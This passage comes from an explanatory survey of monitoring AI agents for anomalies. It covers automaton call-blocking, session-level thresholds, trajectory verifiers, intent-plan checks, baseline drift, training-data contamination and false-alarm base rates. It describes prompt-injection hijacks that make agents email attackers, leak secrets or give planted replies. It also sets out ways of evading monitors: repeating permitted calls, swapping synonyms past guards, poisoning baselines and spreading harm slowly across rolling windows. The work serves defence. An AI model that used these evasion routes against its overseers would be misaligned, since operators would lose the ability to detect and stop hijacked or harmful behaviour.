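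At run time, Praetor tracks the agent's calls through the automaton and blocks any call that has no matching move or whose arguments fail a guard. Dang gives the example of a customer-service agent that always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If an injected instruction leads the agent to email the attacker straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the email because the automaton has no move from reading to emailing.

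The shop's agent would be harder to protect. Suppose the training data includes a few customers with many orders, for whom the agent looked up five or more in a row. After four lookups, the current tool and the three before it are all `look_up_order`, so another lookup leads back to the same state. The automaton then permits 39 lookups in a row just as it permits five. Dang acknowledges that an attacker could repeat a permitted call 100 times and recommends separate rate limits. The guard on the email address would not help much either. The shop writes to a new address for almost every ticket, so it cannot require an exact match, and there is no reason to expect a thief's address to lie far from customers' addresses in an embedding.

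Dang trained Praetor on 400 normal traces and tested it on 100 others. Praetor caused 2 of the 100 tasks to fail by blocking a call they needed. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Most of the wrongly blocked calls belonged to rare sequences, and the rest had slightly unusual arguments. Using 5,000 traces reduced the failure rate to 0.2%, while replacing a fifth of the agent's tools without updating the automaton raised it to 24%.

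Including more preceding tools in each state can stop more attacks, but including too many makes normal tasks fail more often. Dang tested attacks that made three ordinary calls and then a harmful one. All of these attacks succeeded when each state included one preceding tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Including more than three spread the data over too many states, and the share of normal tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five. Three may have worked best partly because the test attacks began with exactly three harmless calls.

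Across a broader set of attacks on three agents with structured jobs, 2.2% succeeded against Praetor, compared with 79.0% without a defence and 12.8% against a firewall that checks calls one at a time. The success rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, whose work varies more. The guards were essential, since an attacker who could try 100 calls and see which ones Praetor blocked found 88% of the permitted moves but caused harm only 1.2% of the time. When Dang replaced words in harmful arguments with synonyms, 18% of the altered versions passed the guards for free text.

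### Thresholds set from normal runs

The methods described so far need either a hand-picked threshold or a strict yes-or-no check. Another approach is to score normal runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it. The SILENT procedure in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) does this for up to three signals. It uses only trusted runs, meaning past runs the operator knows succeeded.

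One signal comes from the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes while processing text. SILENT records them just before each action. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over the trusted runs, then measures how far each step *t* of a new run lies from that mean:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where hₜ is the list of activations and *d* is its length. The run's signal is its largest zₜ, so one very unusual step is enough to make the whole run unusual. The other signals are whether any tool returned an error, and how far the embedding of the agent's text lies from the average for trusted runs.

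These signals have different scales, so SILENT standardises each one before adding them up. For each signal *s*, it subtracts the trusted runs' mean and divides by their standard deviation:

D = Σ (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s).

Suppose the shop cannot access its model's activations and has only two signals, tool errors and text distance. If 10% of trusted runs contain a tool error, the error signal has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a run with an error gets (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 points. If text distances average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a distance of 0.30 adds 2 points, for a total of 5.

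To set the threshold, the operator chooses α, the share of normal runs it is willing to flag. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the trusted runs' scores. With 200 trusted runs and α = 10%, 20 of those runs score above the threshold. If future normal runs resemble the trusted ones, SILENT will wrongly flag about 10% of them, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

The same approach would fix the rate rule. For the strongly bunched agent averaging 5 calls an hour, an operator willing to flag 1% of normal hours would set the alarm at 26 calls rather than 16. But estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data. Naagarajan and Streif's main test had only 64 trusted runs, so a 10% threshold depends on the six or so highest scores, and a 1% threshold would depend on a single run.

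SILENT is designed to detect failures rather than attacks. It was tested on agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, and runs counted as abnormal if the agent left the task undone. In most abnormal runs, the agent gave up and ended with a fluent reply. A hijacked agent might complete both the customer's request and the attacker's without causing a tool error, and the test does not show whether SILENT would detect this.

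| Signal | AUROC for failed runs |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from trusted text | 0.551 |
| Language model asked whether the run had failed | 0.433 |

Counting steps worked better than comparing texts, which was barely better than guessing. On a smaller set of runs, checking for tool errors reached an AUROC of 0.684. An operator without access to activations would therefore lose SILENT's best signal and might do as well by counting steps. The text signal's AUROC also fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, although the agent had not changed. Activations were more reliable, but their AUROC was only 0.624 in runs without any tool error, where failures are quietest.

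### Verifiers trained on faulty sessions

A verifier is a model that classifies an agent's session as correct or faulty. Unlike a baseline of one agent's normal behaviour, it learns from examples of faulty sessions, often from many different agents. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to detect faulty sessions and identify the first wrong step. The agent could then return to the step before the error instead of starting again.

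Few collections of faulty sessions have such labels, so the researchers made their own collection from 34,436 successful sessions. They altered one step in each session and had a language model write a continuation that followed from the error. In the kettle example, they might change the order number in the lookup and let the agent carry on with the wrong order. They knew the correct label because they had chosen the step. Other alterations added pointless loops or made the agent continue after it had finished. This produced 31,742 faulty sessions, which the researchers paired with the originals. Human reviewers who checked 500 samples agreed with the labelled step 94.5% of the time.

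The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these pairs. Tuning raised its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty sessions, from 70.4% to 81.8%. The model improved much more at locating errors. It named the right step and gave a roughly matching description 53.8% of the time, up from 5.5% before tuning. A model twice the size did no better, with or without tuning.

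When all tasks in which an agent acts in a physical environment were left out of its training data, the verifier still reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on them, almost the same as with them included. Its success at locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. All these tests used faults created by the same procedure, so they do not show how well the verifier would detect agents' own errors, let alone deliberate attacks. A general verifier also has no record of a particular agent's habits, so it might accept 40 lookups in one session if they looked like a sensible way to answer the request.

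TrajAD runs during the session and rereads the entire history every few steps, which is expensive. Checking the 42-call hijacked session every five steps would mean reading 180 steps in total, and checking it after every step would mean reading 903, unless the software stores the results of earlier reading. Checking less often saves money but gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a much smaller neural network instead. The network compresses the embeddings of an agent's steps, in order, into 128 numbers and then reconstructs the sequence from them. Poor reconstruction suggests an unusual sequence. The network also checks whether the steps suit the task. Keeping the order was important, because methods that averaged the embeddings reached an F1 of at most 0.69, compared with 0.92 for the network. In an average over 42 steps, a single malicious email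 has a weight of only 1/42. The network did worse on long sessions, with an F1 of 0.87 for 11 or more steps and 0.96 for two to five, because it compresses every session into 128 numbers regardless of length.

Timings from Dang, Naagarajan and Streif and Advani indicate the difference in cost, although the hardware and the amount of text varied:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SILENT, using activations recorded during the run | 0.35 to 1.14 ms per run |
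| Praetor | 2.2 ms per call |
| Trajectory Guard, on a graphics processor | 32 ms per session |
| Trajectory Guard, on an ordinary processor | 161 ms per session |
| Large language models judging through an online service | 557 to 735 ms per session |
| Phi-3-mini, a language model of about TrajAD's size | 892 ms per session |

### Behavioural detectors alongside task checks

All these methods compare an agent with past or typical behaviour. A monitor can also check whether each call fits what the user has requested. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026) tested whether a behavioural detector is still useful when such a check is in place.

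Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools. It then writes a plan that lists the tools the task needs, the arguments the request determines and, in some cases, the order of the calls. Ordinary code compares each call with the plan in about 6 microseconds. Because the model writes the plan before the agent reads any outside text, an injected instruction cannot add a tool to it. For instance, if a user asks who is coming to an event, the plan includes the calendar and contacts but no outgoing email.

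Shavit replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of office, chat, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections. On 76 tasks held back for testing, the full check reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40.4% of normal tasks. Most of the protection came from the list of tools, which alone reduced successful attacks to 10.2% and flagged 16.2% of normal tasks. A lighter version ignored the order of calls and let the agent look up the user's own data freely. It blocked 8.8% of normal tasks and allowed 4.3% of attacks to reach a harmful step. It also flagged further calls for review, so 25.4% of normal tasks had at least one flag.

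For the behavioural detector, Shavit summarised each stretch of 20 calls as a fingerprint: how often the agent used each tool, how much the arguments varied, and the timing of the calls. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance between this fingerprint φ and the normal average μ:

D = √((φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, the formula amounts to counting standard deviations from the mean. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when data is scarce. One version of the detector learned the mean from earlier in the same session, and the other from the same user's past sessions.

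AgentDojo's runs have only three to five calls, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 tasks into longer sessions for twelve simulated users. In some sessions another person took over partway through, in others the user's behaviour changed gradually, and in others an injection hijacked the agent. The table gives the share of abnormal calls each method detected when allowed to flag 5% of normal ones; guessing would detect 5%.

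| Method | Takeover | Gradual change | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the task | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Fingerprint compared with the same session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Fingerprint compared with past sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

The task check was far better at detecting hijacks than either behavioural detector. Shavit also tried adding the check's results to the fingerprint. This did not measurably improve detection on the hijacked calls that the check had let through, though there were only 59 of these. The comparison does not show how many of the 59 the fingerprint would have caught alone, so it does not rule out that the two methods catch slightly different attacks.

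The result was the opposite for account takeovers. The task check did no better than guessing, because an intruder's requests produce their own plans and the agent's calls comply with them. The behavioural detectors found some of these calls but missed at least three quarters. Operators worried about stolen accounts therefore have a reason to keep a behavioural baseline, though those worried only about prompt injection may not.

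These results come from simulated users and recordings of a 2024 model, GPT-4o. In a small live trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the agent read the injected text in all 20 attacked runs and never followed it. The hijack figures therefore measure protection for agents that are easier to manipulate than some current ones.

The detector that learned from the same session performed much better when sessions were longer. With about 51 calls per session, it reached an AUROC of 0.73 for takeovers and 0.77 for gradual change. With about 20 calls, its AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. It could not produce a score until the 20th call, so it was active for only 10% of the calls in the shorter sessions.

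Starting earlier would not help much, because a few calls contain too little information. In AgentDojo, where agents have between 11 and 28 tools, the complete fingerprint has 29 to 63 numbers, far more than four calls can determine. Each call also shifts the proportions a lot. In the kettle session, each tool accounts for 25% of the calls, and one extra lookup would raise the share of lookups to 40%. A window of 20 calls would reduce this noise, but it would span five unrelated tickets at the shop, and a single malicious email would make up only 5% of it.

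## Learning the baseline and keeping it current

All the behavioural models described so far need a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent lacks. This is called the cold-start problem. The operator must either let the agent work for a while before its behaviour can be checked for anomalies, or find a substitute for its history. The baseline then goes out of date as the agent and its work change.

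### How much history a baseline needs

NabaOS observes each new agent for 24 hours without raising alerts. That is enough to record a daily routine, but not weekly variation such as quiet Sundays or Monday backlogs. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with less history raise false alarms and staff lose confidence in them.

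The number of sessions matters as well as the number of days. If one in 1,000 of the shop's support sessions involves a legitimate but unusual request, such as a refund split between two cards, the chance that a history of *n* sessions contains no such request is 0.999^n. At 160 tickets a day, that chance is 85% after one day, 11% after two weeks and 1% after four weeks. An agent that runs once a day would need about twelve years to collect as many sessions as the shop does in four weeks.

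Seasonal events are even harder to capture in a baseline. AWS says its CloudWatch monitoring service trains on at most two weeks of data and can't model one-time events such as Black Friday.

The monitor offers little protection while it learns, and NabaOS's documentation lists attacks in this period among those the detector misses. The shop therefore needs defences that work without history, such as permission rules, scans for known attack patterns, and checks of each call against the user's request, like the one Shavit tested. It could also require an employee to approve every refund at first. That takes staff time and distorts the baseline slightly, since the agent will issue refunds faster once it works alone.

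Some agents never complete a learning period. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* points out that many exist only for one operation and then disappear.

### Borrowed baselines and test runs

A new or short-lived agent can borrow a baseline from similar ones. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a draft specification for monitoring agents, proposes comparing each agent with a peer group that shares its purpose, software or role. A recognised authority signs the list of members, because an agent could otherwise claim to belong to a group with looser limits.

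A group's baseline has to allow for the normal behaviour of all its members, which makes it less sensitive. If one shop's agent regularly opens 30 wholesale orders in a session, a shared limit that allows this would also let most of a theft go through at a shop whose agent never opens more than four. Sharing can also reduce privacy, since a baseline can reveal how a company's customers behave.

Alternatively, the operator can build a baseline from test tasks before release. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes this for agents at financial institutions. It requires at least 500 runs for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. The tasks must include unusual cases and attacks, and people must review at least 10% of the runs. The baseline is the average embedding of the agent's written reasoning. After release, the monitor averages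 the embeddings from the latest 100 runs and measures the cosine distance between that average and the baseline.

The threshold has to allow for the size of both samples. An operator might split the 500 test runs into two halves and base the threshold on the typical distance between the halves' averages. The variance in that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. But in service the monitor compares the 500 test runs with 100 live runs, and the variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50% larger. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this mistake caused about 90% of normal agents in the riskiest tier to be flagged. They corrected it by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the test runs.

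The simulation confirms the statistics, but it used artificial vectors instead of a language model's output, so it doesn't show whether test tasks resemble real work. Customers will probably write things that no tester thought of.

### Misuse in the training history

A baseline learned from live traffic treats any attack in that traffic as normal. Suppose the shop learns from 2,240 sessions over two weeks and sets its threshold so that 1% of them, or 22, score above it. If those sessions include 30 thefts that each score 39, the threshold rises to 39 and the next identical theft raises no alarm.

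Network intrusion detection researchers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues divided about 500 hours of network traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a small model on each. They then ran every packet through all the models and removed the packets that too many models flagged as abnormal. This raised the average detection rate fivefold. The method assumes that each attack is brief, because an attack that persists throughout the history looks normal in every slice. Their remedy for persistent attacks was to compare models from different sites.

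Some detectors tolerate contaminated training data much better than others. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. When they added attack records equal to 1% of the normal training data and labelled them normal, four detectors lost about half or more of their F1 score. These included the detector that had performed best on clean data, which fell from 0.881 to 0.440. Four others lost at most 0.068 under any type or amount of contamination tested, up to 10%.

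The worst affected detectors included those that compare a new record with its nearest neighbours in the training data. One measured the distance to the fifth-nearest record, so a handful of stored attacks could make similar ones look normal. The four more robust detectors summarised the whole dataset, which diluted the attacks, but they may be less robust against someone who designs the contamination. One of the four used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data by its main directions of variation. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) had already studied ways to manipulate a PCA-based detector's training data so that it missed later attacks. Ozbek and colleagues also set their thresholds using clean, labelled data, which an agent's operator may not have.

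None of these studies includes a comparable test on AI agents, but the same reasoning suggests that lists of known tools and domains are especially fragile. NabaOS adds a new resource to the list the first time an agent uses it, so if a hijacked agent contacts the attacker's server, the operator gets one alert and later visits raise none.

### What makes normal behaviour change

Drift is a change over time in what is normal for an agent. The operator causes some of it by rewriting the agent's instructions, adding a tool or choosing a new model. Dang's test of Praetor with replaced tools showed that an outdated baseline can then badly disrupt normal work. Other changes come from outside, such as a holiday rush or a new group of customers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes another cause, updates to the documents that an agent searches, which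 change what the agent knows even if its model and instructions stay the same.

A model's provider can also change it without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) examined how an evaluating model's preferences influence agents that adapt to it. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, it found a clear effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and an effect of exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The model name, which included a fixed date, was the same, and the paper attributes the difference to a silent update. A software fault could also produce exact zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure had not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another case, in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within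 two months under one model name.

Drift may itself be an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes an attacker who keeps giving high ratings to replies that leak internal information. If the agent learns from ratings, it gradually leaks more.

### Resetting the baseline after a known change

When an operator knows that something has changed, it can start a new baseline instead of waiting for the old one to adapt. Keeping a separate baseline for each combination of model, instructions and tools also lets the operator restore the right one if it rolls back an upgrade. Sharif proposes that each deployment produce a signed record, so that a sudden change in behaviour without one raises an alarm. This alarm would also go off after a silent update by the provider, and it might miss an attacker who strikes during a genuine deployment.

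Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend that when the model version changes, the operator suspend the agent, discard the baseline, repeat the test runs and reinstate the agent only if it passes. They also call for new tests when the agent's instructions change. The model's provider would decide when the version changed, and the shop would then have no automated customer support until 500 runs were complete.

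Parallel running avoids the interruption. The shop sends copies of incoming tickets to the new version while the old one continues to answer customers, and builds the new baseline from how the new version handles the copies. The shop's software must intercept the new version's refunds and emails, or customers would receive them twice. The new version therefore receives simulated confirmations, which may affect what it does next. Parallel running also roughly doubles the cost of the model, and it is impossible after a silent update because the old version is no longer available.

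A cheaper check is to give both versions the same test tasks. *RADE* (2026) suggests using a permanent set of tasks and a fresh set, and measuring how often the outcome changes:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)),

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Some of these differences are random. In research cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same version of a model disagreed with itself at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when asked again. If 8% of outcomes change after an upgrade, much of that could be noise.

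The measure also misses changes within one type of outcome, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Still, an operator can repeat the permanent tasks every night to look for silent updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes blocking any update that fails preset safety and performance standards.

### Rolling windows and frozen baselines

Many changes have no clear starting date. A rolling baseline handles them by using only a recent period, such as the past week, that moves forward each day. A frozen baseline keeps using the original period.

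AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually raise alarms every day. AWS also lets customers choose how quickly its anomaly models adapt, but its *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* cautions that faster adaptation makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal.

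A steady increase shows how much a rolling baseline can miss. Suppose the shop's agent makes 640 calls a day, and its use then grows by 10% a day. The shop raises an alarm when a day's calls exceed three times the average of the previous seven days, much like NabaOS's rule for hourly calls. Once growth has lasted a week, the ratio of each day's calls to that average is

7 / (1.1⁻¹ + 1.1⁻² + … + 1.1⁻⁷) = 1.44.

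The ratio stays at 1.44 for as long as the growth continues, so it never triggers the alarm. After 30 days the agent makes about 11,200 calls a day, 17 times as many as at the start. Even growth of 38% a day would not trigger the alarm, although it would increase use by a factor of more than 15,000 in 30 days.

A frozen baseline would raise an alarm on day 12, when use first exceeds three times its original level. It would do so whether the cause was a data thief or a successful advertising campaign, and it would repeat the alarm every day until someone reset it. Longer windows fall between the two:

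| Period used as the baseline | First alarm at 10% growth a day | First alarm at 3% growth a day |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 7 days | Never | Never |
| Previous 30 days | Day 21, at 7.4 times the original use | Never |
| Previous 90 days | Day 13, at 3.5 times | Never |
| Original period (frozen) | Day 12, at 3.1 times | Day 38, at 3.1 times |

With a longer window, growth must be slower to go undetected, but slow enough growth always will. At 3% a day, use would reach 14 times its original level after 90 days without triggering an alarm from any of the rolling baselines. A fixed threshold is better at catching steady growth, although AWS presents automatically updated baselines as a way to catch gradual drift that fixed thresholds miss.

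In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the same trade-off in a simulation of five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The monitor reduced the group's behaviour to one number and compared it with that number's mean and standard deviation over a reference period. Ordinary learning caused repeated alarms when the reference period was fixed, but few when it was a rolling window of 200 steps.

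The researchers then made one agent start giving a planted reply, eventually 75% of the time. The rolling monitor detected the attack when the agent reached this rate within 10 steps. When the agent took 800 steps to reach it, the monitor mostly missed the attack, and the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and did not recover.

Helm and colleagues also proved why slow attacks succeed. If behaviour shifts and stays shifted, a rolling monitor can detect the change only until the new behaviour fills the window. After that, the alarm rate returns to its usual level. An attacker can therefore spread a fixed number of harmful replies over enough windows that the change within each is too small to detect. The proof assumes that normal observations are independent and don't drift, which the researchers acknowledge was untrue even in their simulation. They conjecture, but have not proved, that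 no monitor can accept all legitimate change and also catch every slow attacker.

Information from outside the agent's behaviour can make the choice easier. If the shop's calls grow because it has more customers, the number of tickets should grow too, and calls per ticket should stay near four. With a frozen baseline for calls per ticket, the advertising campaign would not trigger an alarm, but a thief who added lookups to existing tickets would. A thief could still avoid detection by opening new tickets.

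### Defences against slow changes

One defence is to keep two baselines. Sharif recommends comparing a rolling 24-hour window with a 90-day reference and raising an alarm when the two diverge significantly. As the table shows, a 90-day average can catch growth of 10% a day almost as early as a frozen baseline. But it adapts slowly to legitimate changes. If the shop's traffic suddenly quadrupled and stayed there, an alarm set at three times the 90-day average would sound every day for ten days, compared with one day for the seven-day average.

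An absolute ceiling does not drift, so a limit of 3,000 calls a day would catch the 10% growth on day 17. But it might also stop the agent on Black Friday, and on an ordinary day a thief could make more than 2,300 extra lookups without exceeding it. Someone must also raise the ceiling as the business grows. AWS recommends monitoring each agent's spending as a further safeguard, because bills can reveal gradual increases that operational measurements miss.

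Operators can also require a person to approve each change to the baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool that lets users mark alerts as true or false and uses these labels to propose a new set of reference examples. The tool tests both the old and new sets before accepting the change. The labels should come from someone other than the person whose sessions triggered the alerts, or an intruder could approve their own behaviour.

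Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rules, a person must read at least 50 runs for each new baseline of a high-risk agent, which takes about four hours at five minutes a run. Reviewers can miss slow changes if they compare each baseline only with the previous one. Growth of 1% a day is only 7% from one week to the next, but a 38-fold increase over a year.

Finally, the monitor can exclude flagged sessions from learning, so that an attack it detects can't make later attacks look normal. However, it still learns from attacks that raise no alarm, and it can fail to adapt when normal behaviour changes. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) encountered this second problem in *ConfGuard*, with an agent that schedules maintenance for aircraft engines. Their monitor compares each prediction of an engine's remaining life with recent predictions that it has accepted. If the monitor wrongly rejects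 a genuine change, its history stays the same, so it may reject the following predictions too.

These repeated rejections made false alarms far more common than expected. The researchers first set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate by treating each prediction separately, as if the monitor accepted them all. On one set of engines, the monitor then flagged 14% of normal readings. To fix this, they ran the monitor through the complete histories of normal engines and adjusted the thresholds based on the false alarms it raised. Across the full test data, the revised monitor flagged 2.7% of normal readings.

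## False alarms and the rarity of attacks

ConfGuard's revised monitor flagged 2.7% of normal readings. Whether an operator can tolerate such a rate depends on how often real problems occur.

### Calculating the share of true alarms

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on three quantities. The base rate π is the share of all sessions that contain an attack. The detection rate *d* is the share of those sessions that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate *f* is the share of normal sessions that it flags. Among *N* sessions, π*N* contain an attack and (1 − π)*N* are normal, so the monitor raises *d*π*N* true alarms and *f*(1 − π)*N* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms removes *N*:

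precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions, 10 of which are hijacked, and the monitor detects 90% of hijacked sessions and flags 1% of normal ones. The monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about eleven of every twelve alarms an employee investigates will be false (a precision of 8.3%).

Better detection hardly changes this result. If the monitor found all ten hijacks, precision would rise only to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15.3%. About half the alarms are true when *f* equals π*d*, so a monitor has to be wrong about normal sessions roughly as rarely as attacks occur. With 90% detection, precision varies as follows:

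| Sessions with an attack | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

The base rate is usually the least certain of the three numbers. An operator can estimate the false positive rate by reviewing alarms, but attacks that raise no alarm don't show up in its records.

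A monitor with low precision can still be useful. At one hijack per 1,000 sessions, the shop's 4,800 monthly tickets would produce about 48 false alarms and four true ones. If each takes five minutes to check, the shop would spend a little over four hours a month to find four hijacks. The same alarms would be far more disruptive if each automatically suspended the agent while a customer was waiting.

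### Earlier warnings from intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that wrote 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belonged to an intrusion.

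Even a detector that found every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, a detector that found 70% of intrusions would have 58% true alarms. Axelsson also considered a looser detector that raised 100 false alarms a day. Since there were only two intrusions to find, at most 2% of its alarms could be true.

Axelsson expected staff to ignore such a detector. No experiments had tested how security staff responded to false alarms, so the paper relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The two anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison raised false alarms at least ten times too often. Detectors trained on sequences of Unix system calls, like the one Forrest and colleagues pioneered,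 came much closer to the required rate.

Axelsson assumed that each intrusion affected only one short group of records. An intruder who uses a stolen account for days gives a detector many chances to catch the intrusion, so the requirement is less strict. The shop's attacker needs only one session, which is closer to Axelsson's assumption.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors that researchers had reported as successful. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Errors are also more serious in security than in many other uses of machine learning, because an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, while a shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation. Network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and when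 a detector flags something unusual, the analyst still has to work out what it means. These points all apply to AI agents too.

### Errors add up over a session

Many monitors score each call separately, which gives them many chances to be wrong about one session. If errors are independent, the chance that a normal session of *n* calls raises at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

where *f* is now the false positive rate per call. An error rate of 1% per call flags 3.9% of four-call sessions and 33.1% of 40-call sessions. To flag only 1% of the 40-call sessions, the monitor would need an error rate of about 0.025% per call, or one in 4,000.

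False alarms are seldom independent. An office manager with twelve orders causes a run of unusual lookups, so the false alarms tend to fall in the same session. If every call in a flagged session raised an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% per call would flag only 1% of sessions. For sessions of 40 calls, the true figure will normally lie between 1% and the 33% expected if false alarms were independent, and the operator has to measure it on whole sessions.

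Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found that false alarms were a serious problem in an experiment with two agents. One agent held a secret, such as a software password, and the other kept asking for it. Before each call, a classifier used the first agent's activations to predict whether it was about to reveal the secret. For Qwen3-32B, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the classifier caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret.

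Sessions in which the second agent asked for the secret had about 20 scored calls on average. At that length, a 5% false alarm rate per call would flag 64% of harmless sessions if errors were independent. Raghav found that stopping the agent at the first alarm would end most harmless sessions, and that having a second monitor check the text did not solve the problem. The classifier learned from labelled leaks and was not a behavioural baseline, but a baseline that scores every call has just as many chances to err.

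One solution is to set the threshold from the scores of whole normal sessions, as SILENT does. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested related methods on step-by-step answers to mathematics problems. Two methods that calibrated a single threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limit over the whole sequence of steps and detected wrong answers earlier than more complicated methods did. A threshold set this way is stricter for each step, so an attack that shows up in only one call is easier to miss.

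### What balanced tests hide

Researchers usually test detectors on datasets in which attacks are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, TrajAD, Trajectory Guard and Zavrak's classifiers. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal sessions, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies. None of the studies varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. Only the Praetor study tested its detector against attackers who adapted to it.

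Precision can fall sharply when abnormal traces are rarer than they were in the published test. TraceAegis reached a precision of 96.7% in the clinic test, where about half the traces were abnormal. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 37% if 2% of traces were abnormal and about 3% if 0.1% were.

Abbasi and colleagues then measured this effect on their own detectors, using AgentDrift, the collection of generated sessions described earlier. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and calculated precision for a service in which 2% of sessions are hijacked:

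| What the detector reads | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural measurements without tool names | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behavioural measurements and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of calls and behavioural measurements | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

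The second detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At one hijack per 1,000 sessions, its precision would be 0.4%. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

The text detector had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms in 825 normal sessions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and about 15% if one in 1,000 were. The detector also benefited from the generator's templates, as described earlier.

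Precision depended nearly as much on which normal sessions the test included. The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the normal sessions were all ordinary, 7.6% with the test set's mixture and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. A shop with many office managers among its customers would therefore get lower precision than one with the same number of attacks but simpler customer sessions.

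#### Unfamiliar tools

The researchers next hid the names of some tools to simulate a service adding new tools. When every tool was familiar, the sequence detector ranked sessions best and the detector without tool names ranked them worst. The order changed when about half the calls used familiar tools. When no calls did, the order was completely reversed, with an AUROC of 0.830 for the detector without tool names, 0.787 for the one with tool counts and 0.674 for the sequence detector.

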